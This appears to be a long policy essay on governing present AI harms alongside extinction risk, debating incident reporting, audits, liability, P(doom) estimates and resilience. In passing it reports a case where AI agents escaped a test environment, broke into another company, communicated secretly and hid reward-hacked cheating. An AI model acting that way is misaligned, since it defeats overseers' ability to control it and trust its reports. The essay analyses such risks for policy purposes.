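Some critics would reject this joint approach. The linguist Emily Bender has argued that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru links their outlook to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would talk to the other side, though they see a slim chance of agreement on a few measures, such as audits. A legislature can pass a useful law without agreement among researchers, as long as the measures in it work.

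### Catastrophe by accumulation

Another argument for governing the risks together is that present harms might lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes extinction or permanent decline. In the "accumulative" kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

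Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices have given criminals ways into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system causes the collapse, and each of the earlier problems might have been manageable alone.

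Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This is a good reason to expect that a collapse would be global, but a weaker reason to expect that it would be permanent, and it doesn't show that everyone would die. RAND's researchers found that even a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore supports concern about existential risk, which includes permanent collapse, more than concern about extinction. She sees no reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one, but she doesn't estimate how likely either is, and she leaves testing the idea to future simulations.

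The two paths call for different kinds of monitoring. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulating risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, but for years a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules. By the time the weakness became obvious, the system was fragile. A government that waits for an accident before acting on AI might likewise get no warning. After the 2008 crisis, central banks used stress tests more, to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests societies need comparable tests for their dependence on AI, though nobody has developed them yet.

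The accumulative path gives people who care mainly about humanity's survival a reason to take some present harms seriously. But that shouldn't be the main reason to act on them. Refusing someone a loan because of their race is wrong even if it doesn't make the collapse of civilisation any more likely.

### Five measures and what each would do

Stix and Maas only sketch their four areas, and don't test whether one rule would serve both purposes. That depends on how the harm comes about. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction. One is misuse or accidents, especially with biological weapons, and the other is loss of control to AI systems with goals of their own.

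| Measure | Present harms it could reduce | Routes to extinction it could help block |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Wrongful decisions, fraud, unsafe products | Loss of control, by revealing near misses |
| Independent audits | Discrimination, privacy loss, unsafe products | Weapons and loss of control, by testing what models can do |
| Model security | Fraud and abuse using stolen models | Weapons; loss of control only if the rules also keep the model in |
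| Developer liability | Harms with a victim who can sue | Either route, but weakly |
| Rules on particular uses | Discrimination, surveillance, unsafe automation | Loss of control over weapons and infrastructure |

**Incident reporting.** Three hundred complaints about the same hiring program reveal a pattern that a single complaint would not. Reports from developers could also reveal that AI systems have begun to evade their operators. How useful a report is depends on the questions on the form. A form designed for consumer complaints might record the Hugging Face breach as a break-in, with a date and a list of losses, and omit how the model got out. Reports also miss attackers who keep their plans secret, and the gradual weakening that worries Vredenburgh.

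Independent auditors need a legal right to examine AI systems, and one law could grant it for both present and future risks. One auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the decisions. Another might test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen or tries to deceive its operators. These audits require different skills and often different timing. An auditor can check a lending system for bias just before a bank adopts it, but a model that could escape from its developer needs testing before the company gives it wide powers internally, even if the company never intends to sell it.

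**Model security.** A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it can try to remove its safeguards. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines and generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Protecting such a system from theft matters a great deal for the misuse route, but it helps less with present harms, many of which come from companies using their own products as intended. Ordinary security is also designed to keep intruders out, so a developer guarding against loss of control has to stop the model from getting out as well.

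Developer liability lets victims recover their losses and gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only up to what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company's is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Its financial incentive to remove the risk is therefore a thousand times too small. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for large accidents if insurers inspect what they cover, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or compensate.

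**Rules on particular uses.** The European Union's AI Act links the seriousness of a risk largely to where people use a system. This suits hiring, policing and benefits, where the harm the same software does can depend heavily on the setting. It also helps with loss of control, since a rule against letting AI run a water supply unsupervised removes one way a hostile system could do harm. Sætra and Danaher support extra care with infrastructure but consider the approach insufficient. A general-purpose model has no single use, and it may become dangerous inside a laboratory before anyone has decided how to use it.

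Some policies address both present and future risks, but to different degrees. Audits come closest to averting both, provided someone pays for auditors for each. Liability and rules on uses mainly address present harms, and model security is mainly a safeguard against misuse.

### Where the concerns conflict

A company that publishes a model's weights helps outsiders check the model for bias and helps small firms compete, as the *Noema* essay noted, but it can't take the weights back. If testers later discover that the model can help someone make a pathogen, the company can correct its own copy but not the thousands that others have downloaded.

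The two camps' interests partly overlap in this conflict. Ashby points out that most deepfakes are pornographic images of women who never consented, and that widely available image generators make them cheaper to produce. People concerned with those women therefore have their own reason to oppose some open releases. Governments can also reduce the conflict by giving approved researchers access to unpublished models. That would meet much of the need to check for bias, but it would do little for small companies and leave large developers with more power. A case-by-case rule based on what a model can do looks better than a general policy for or against openness.

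Rules triggered by computing power are easier to reconcile with work on present harms. They apply to models that took more than a set amount of computation to train, because those models are usually the most capable. A small program that screens tenants would fall far below the limit and could still treat thousands of people unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues mention that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models partly because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally disruptive. This is a good argument against using computing power as the only trigger. A law could require tests for dangerous abilities in models above the limit, and tests for discrimination wherever software decides who gets a job or a home, though it would need a second set of inspectors.

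Limits on AI development are much harder to justify as a response to both present and future risks. A ban on larger models would prevent harms that only those models could cause, but it wouldn't correct faulty systems already in use. It would also delay benefits, perhaps including better medicine for the people most affected by present harms. Some critics of the industry might welcome slower development for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs, but few of those reasons would justify halting it for decades.

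Vredenburgh shows that a government can follow the precautionary principle and still accept a significant risk of extinction. The principle is, roughly, that governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose each of 100 new models adds a 0.01% chance of extinction, and a government steps in only when the chance exceeds 0.1%. If it judged each model separately, it would approve all 100 and accept a total risk of almost 1%, which it would have rejected had it judged them together. The principle doesn't specify which way to judge them, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view. To justify limiting development, a government would need evidence about the combined risk, which work on present harms is unlikely to produce.

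### The argument from human frailty

If most shared measures correct ordinary failures, such as careless design or weak supervision, perhaps governments need nothing else. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view as the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with some human failing, such as recklessness, malice, limited knowledge or poor regulation. Correcting those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and governments already have other reasons to correct them. On this view, governments have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

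Much of this argument is persuasive. A terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon is a human problem, and so is an official who trusts a faulty system because of its maker's advertising. Better supervision might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, whatever anyone believed about extinction. A government can also start some of the proposed work at once.

The claim that every route to extinction requires a human failing is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and behave reasonably, but whose discoveries are dangerous when combined. A defender of the claim could reply that not foreseeing the combination was itself a failing. But if every unforeseen result counts as a failing, the claim is true by definition and no longer helps identify what to correct.

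The last premise fails even if the others hold. Even if correcting human failings would reduce the risk, it doesn't follow that governments need little separate work on extinction scenarios, because someone has to find out which failings are relevant. An engineer who leaves a test system connected to the internet has made a minor mistake if the model can only answer questions, but a grave one if it can break into other companies' computers. To tell the difference, the engineer needs research on what models might do. A regulator needs the same research to decide whether an unexplained change in a model's behaviour is a software fault or an attempt at deception.

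People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. General advice to be careful would not show which side that is. A more modest conclusion still holds. Most of the money can go to ordinary supervision and enforcement, as long as some goes to studying how AI systems might escape them.

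### Work specific to extinction risk

Extra work on extinction risk is easier to justify when it builds on measures that already address present harms. Suppose an audit office with 50 staff is already worth its cost because it reduces fraud and discrimination. Adding four people to test models for deception and weapons knowledge costs four salaries, so the reduction in extinction risk has to be worth only those salaries, not the cost of the whole office. But if the existing staff would have noticed most of the dangerous behaviour anyway, the four new staff reduce the risk only a little further.

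They would do work that the rest of the office had no reason to do. A hiring regulator has no reason to test whether a model can copy itself to another data centre, or to inspect a powerful system that a company uses only for its own research. Separate regulators for energy, banking and defence might not notice that their sectors had all come to depend on the same few AI systems. Kasirzadeh proposes that such regulators share their data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI development. Somebody would have to combine the data and run the stress tests that Vredenburgh wants.

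Preparing for an emergency also requires separate attention. Officials trying to contain an AI system would need to know within hours whether closing a data centre would help if copies were running abroad, whereas courts applying liability law can decide months later who pays for a failed product. The specialists preparing for such an emergency would also have to work out beforehand what evidence would justify limiting development, because a government could not count on people concerned mainly with present harms to have their own reasons for supporting limits.

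## The case that extinction estimates are too weak to guide policy

Officials who ask what evidence would justify limits on AI often get an estimate of extinction risk. In September 2026 it was usually Evan Hubinger's 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on any such number. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

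They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects. They worry that officials will mistake a guess for the result of a tested method because it is stated as a number, though they don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead. They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence.

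### Past cases, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to past cases, derive the figure from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from what happened to similar drivers, and a different choice of comparison group might change the answer by 20%. Choosing a comparison group is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these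 shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No catastrophic asteroid impact has occurred in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, modelled catastrophe from out-of-control AI and arrived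 at 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and the result is still a guess if the inputs are guesses.

The nearest thing to the asteroid method is a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, its AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. Checking the predictions about small losses might teach people something about the large ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. But while small and large asteroids obey the same physics, today's AI accidents may not resemble those of a far more capable system. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that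 AI has caused too few deaths to establish a reliable trend.

The remaining basis for estimates is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants in a large forecasting tournament gave for their figures and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

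### The estimates in dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in the risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the best exercise of its kind.

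AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Respondents answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of those respondents. In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

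The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures come from the panel that Narayanan advises. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

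| Forecasters | Outcome | Median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (0.25–12%) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (about 0–1%) |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date given | 10% (1–25%) |
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

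Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the range of the middle half of the AI Impacts answers and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The medians measure different outcomes, though. A researcher who gave 10% in the AI Impacts survey may have expected AI systems to take permanent control without killing anybody. The 2026 panel's figures exclude that outcome but include disasters with billions of survivors. Only the tournament's figures are estimates of extinction alone, and they predate ChatGPT.

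Small changes in a question can also change the answers substantially. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection effects.

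Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply to its survey, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to choose round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion may be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

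Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias raises estimates of extinction risk. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. Who chooses to take part can greatly affect the result. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the median answer from a Harvard University audience to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was around 50%.

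A published estimate can also influence later ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' agreement with the human median adds little evidence for that figure, because language models learn from text in which people have repeated it for years.

Personal estimates vary even more. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knew enough to give an estimate. The Oxford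 philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects the superforecasters are closest, but says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

Estimates differ partly because people make different assumptions about what governments will do. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, while Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, said about 50% without giving a date. Forecasters who give low figures may likewise be assuming that governments will step in. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that nobody can use such a figure to argue against regulation, since the forecaster may have assumed there would be regulation.

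### What discussion and track records have shown

Months of discussion mostly failed to bring forecasters closer together, which suggests that they weren't simply missing one another's evidence. The tournament's organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, although there was money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group of 22 people. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants who were concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would do most to change their minds, but Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) note in *Why They Disagree* that months of structured discussion produced little agreement.

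Koçak and colleagues also used language models to extract the arguments that guests had made on a popular interview podcast. The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mainly about what causes what and what will happen. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but researchers can study the questions that divide them. Evidence about whether people can regain control after a failure would bear on both men's conclusions.

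Forecasters' records so far give little indication of whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology.

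This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 view that anyone who had to trust some of the figures should choose the superforecasters', because superforecasters usually predict better than subject experts. On these questions they didn't, and on AI they did worse. But underestimating progress doesn't show that they underestimated the danger. The 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. That makes fast progress a reason to raise an estimate, but the reason rests on the judgment of another group of forecasters. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the institute also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks, which favours the low figures.

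Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, had warned with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers, even from a long record. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that he never gives a figure below 1%. This flaw affects only his forecasts of the rarest events, so luck on the other questions hides it. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under a common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

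That goes too far. Their calculation gives the two forecasters different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. Suppose instead that someone asks the second forecaster only about 300 independent long shots, each with a true chance close to zero. He gives each of them 1%, so he expects about three to happen. If he were right, the chance that none happened would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%.$$

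A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to show that he forecasts badly. But they would test his forecast of extinction from AI only if they were similar to the question of whether AI will cause extinction, and nobody has a few hundred questions like that.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can refuse the bet, but they can't refuse a law. An official who relies on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the people the law burdens, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on openly released AI models, which the state would have to justify to everyone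 who uses them.

This is a strong argument against a halt justified by a survey. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, an inspector could take away a laboratory's seventeenth advanced chip. That would require a better reason than the median answer to a questionnaire that one in ten researchers returned.

But the state owes citizens a reason, which needn't include a probability. A minister could say that an AI system has already left a test environment and broken into another company, and anyone can examine the records. She could also say that two groups of informed people argued for months and remained more than a hundredfold apart in their estimates of extinction risk. That is a good reason to fund research, though it wouldn't justify banning anything. Monitoring burdens citizens much less than a halt does. Where it requires companies to open their records, the state owes them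 a reason too, and it can often cite the harms their products already cause.

### From "unreliable" to "ignore"

Some critics conclude from the weak estimates that there should be no policy at all. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" and that attention to existential risk distracts from harms people can observe. But an unreliable forecast isn't evidence that the danger is absent.

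Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake in principle, since they say governments should do something about existential risk. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader, whom AI Snake Oil identifies as Aryeh Englander, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction raises it. He accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high as well.

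They discuss only reasons why the estimates may be too high. They explain in a footnote that people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom carry the burden of proof. This is fair in a debate about a halt, but a ministry deciding whether to investigate has to consider that the estimates may be too low as well as too high.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is also weaker for an official than for a forecaster. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under the usual scoring rules, that person can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, even though they think the risk is as likely as not to be thousands of times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the average may not express what the person really believes. But it is the right figure for an official comparing expected losses, because nearly all of the expected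 loss comes from the possibility that the risk is 1%.

How reliable an estimate a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The monitoring programme in the earlier example was worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above 1 in 800,000. The sceptics in the institute's small group gave 0.12% for a somewhat broader outcome, nearly a thousand times that threshold, so the programme could be worthwhile even if their estimate were hundreds of times too high. If the programme removed only a millionth of the risk instead of a thousandth, the threshold would be 0.125%. The superforecasters' median would then justify the programme, but the sceptics' figure would fall just short.

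A halt is much more sensitive to the estimates. Suppose that it did as much harm as 40 million deaths, through delayed medicines and lost income, and removed half of the risk. The threshold would be

$$\frac{40\text{ million}}{0.5 \times 8\text{ billion}} = 1\%.$$

The tournament's AI experts, who put the risk at 3%, would support this halt, while its superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, would oppose it. A government that can't tell which group to believe has no good basis for choosing. Another of Hanania's readers wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. That is true of monitoring, but not of any measure whose threshold for adoption lies between those figures.

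Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true risk may be lower than all of these figures. They hinted at what they would call low in a reply to Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They said an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times smaller, or roughly 1 in 7,000. They don't offer this as their own estimate, but it too is far above 1 in 800,000.

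Officials could also record that they do not know the odds. *We're all going to die?*, by the political scientist who writes the newsletter hegemon, distinguishes risk, where past cases give the odds, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to count. It places existential threats in the second group, but treats them as worth discussing even if the odds are minuscule. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while the public takes it as a measurement.

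*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends using two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. Plausibility is the degree to which the evidence leaves the claim open, calculated as one minus the belief in its opposite. If the evidence gives 1% support to the claim that a catastrophe is coming and 60% to the claim that none is, belief in a catastrophe is 1% and its plausibility is 40%. The 39-point gap represents ignorance, which a single estimate of 10% would hide. A wide gap suggests funding research before funding anything drastic. The method still requires someone to judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim.

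Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities to events such as human extinction is useful and can inform policy. For a monitoring budget, she seems to be right, because a very rough estimate is enough.

### The trouble with endless speculative dangers

The critics' best reply is that governments have to prioritise. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point at the start of their essay, noting that governments "don't worry too much about x-risk [existential risk] from alien invasions". Without reliable probabilities, a ministry can't tell which speculative dangers should get its next analyst, and it may choose those with the best-connected advocates.

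Asking what staff could observe and what a government could do excludes the aliens, but it doesn't settle when to stop investigating the remaining dangers. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, and the first test went ahead three years later. A few physicists took a speculative danger seriously, and their answer allowed everyone to stop investigating it.

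Nobody can do that calculation for AI, so monitoring might never end. A government could set its own limits by funding a small office for five years, writing down in advance which findings would raise or lower its concern, and shrinking the office if nothing relevant turned up. The list of findings could start with the events that the institute's 22 participants looked for. If nobody can name such findings for a speculative danger, it has a much weaker claim to its own office.

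### Resilience without extinction at the centre

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative starts from the view, shared by people who fear extinction, that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, including ones that have nothing to do with superintelligence. They said so in a follow-up essay on AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what the panels considered necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending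 on preparation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think computer security is in worse shape, because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophic risk. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, says a major cyberattack could cause losses beyond what insurers can absorb, and it doesn't cover severe state-backed attacks. Five years ago Narayanan was already teaching his students that a chain of failures could bring down most of the internet for a long time. So although he and Kapoor find Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated, they think it "deserves study at the very least". They also worry about slow damage, such as news sites losing readers to chatbots.

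Their general remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include disease surveillance, secure software and essential services that keep running when a network fails. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in few hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one leak can defeat it, while resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may later need harsher, less effective measures.

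A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal takes a similar position, drawing on environmental politics. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They argue that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war started with the help of AI would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. They complain that RAND's researchers set nuclear war aside because there are too few warheads, but accepted that AI might secretly produce gases to overheat the planet. They ask why an AI system that could take over factories on that scale couldn't also build more warheads.

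One possible answer is that inspectors track uranium and plutonium much more closely than industrial gases. RAND's researchers shared some of the doubt. The broader criticism is a good one, because an analyst who asks only whether everyone would die can classify a war that kills two billion people as "not an extinction risk", and a minister who reads only that label may become less concerned about it.

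Both essays depend on separating well-grounded dangers from speculative ones, and the line is harder to draw than either suggests. Narayanan's scenario, in which most of the internet fails for months, has never happened, but it counts as well grounded because each step in it is familiar. The better-grounded cases also rely on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed certain tests, such as matching expert teams at solving laboratory problems with viruses. These figures are easier to use than an estimate of extinction because they concern a known kind of disaster and a test that someone can run, but they are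 still opinions.

Steps towards loss of control can become familiar too. Breakthrough Journal's account of the Hugging Face breach says that the agents communicated secretly and covered up their cheating because training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected. The essay attributes this to poor engineering, not to will or consciousness. MIRI's argument doesn't require consciousness either, only unintended behaviour that developers can't easily see, which is close to what the essay describes. Such behaviour is still very far from human extinction, but there is now a recorded case of the first step. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, objects to the way Narayanan and Kapoor put "speculative risk" in a separate category and then give it low priority. A ministry that did this would at least need someone to notice when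 a risk no longer belonged in that category.

### Where the critics part from standing attention

In practice, the two sides support most of the same policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a top goal of policy. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both groups support transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to keep track of AI. They also want to keep AI systems from controlling critical services on their own.

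The two positions differ on work that only the possibility of extinction or permanent loss of control would justify. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect people from well-grounded dangers and accept any protection against extinction as a by-product. A supporter of standing attention would also assign a few people to study extinction itself. Both would test whether a model can copy itself to other computers, because a criminal could soon use that ability. But under RAND's condition that an AI system would have to keep running without human maintainers, someone would also have to judge how close the economy had come to making that possible. No programme against fraud, epidemics or cyberattacks needs that judgement. Resilience planners would want backups in case a power station failed, but they would have little reason to ask whether it could run with no people left.

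The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle whether to pay for that work. To justify rejecting it, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the analysts would learn nothing useful or would do more good preparing for the next pandemic.

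## What a small chance of extinction is worth to a government

Governments can already compare pandemic preparation with safer roads or cleaner water by using cost-benefit analysis. Officials estimate a policy's benefits and costs in money, and support the policy if the benefits are larger. For decades, regulators have put a price on human lives to decide which safety rules are worth having. Applying the method to human extinction requires the same kind of price, though that may sound grotesque.

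### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for changes in prices and incomes, and in 2012 it was $9.1 million. Economists estimate these values by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and how much buyers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets.

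Officials disagree about the figure. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on it issued less than two years earlier, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to support rules the agency wanted.

The method also stops making sense for very large risks, because the official value can only price a small cut in everyone's risk. Multiplying $14.2 million by 340 million Americans would price the nation's survival at $4.8 quadrillion. That is more than 150 times what the US economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it.

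### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They think the argument from future generations would also justify cutting pensions to build sealed underground colonies for minute reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could keep for long. An argument based on what living citizens would pay for their own safety avoids this problem. American agencies could also apply it by extending a practice they already have, because they have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since the Reagan administration.

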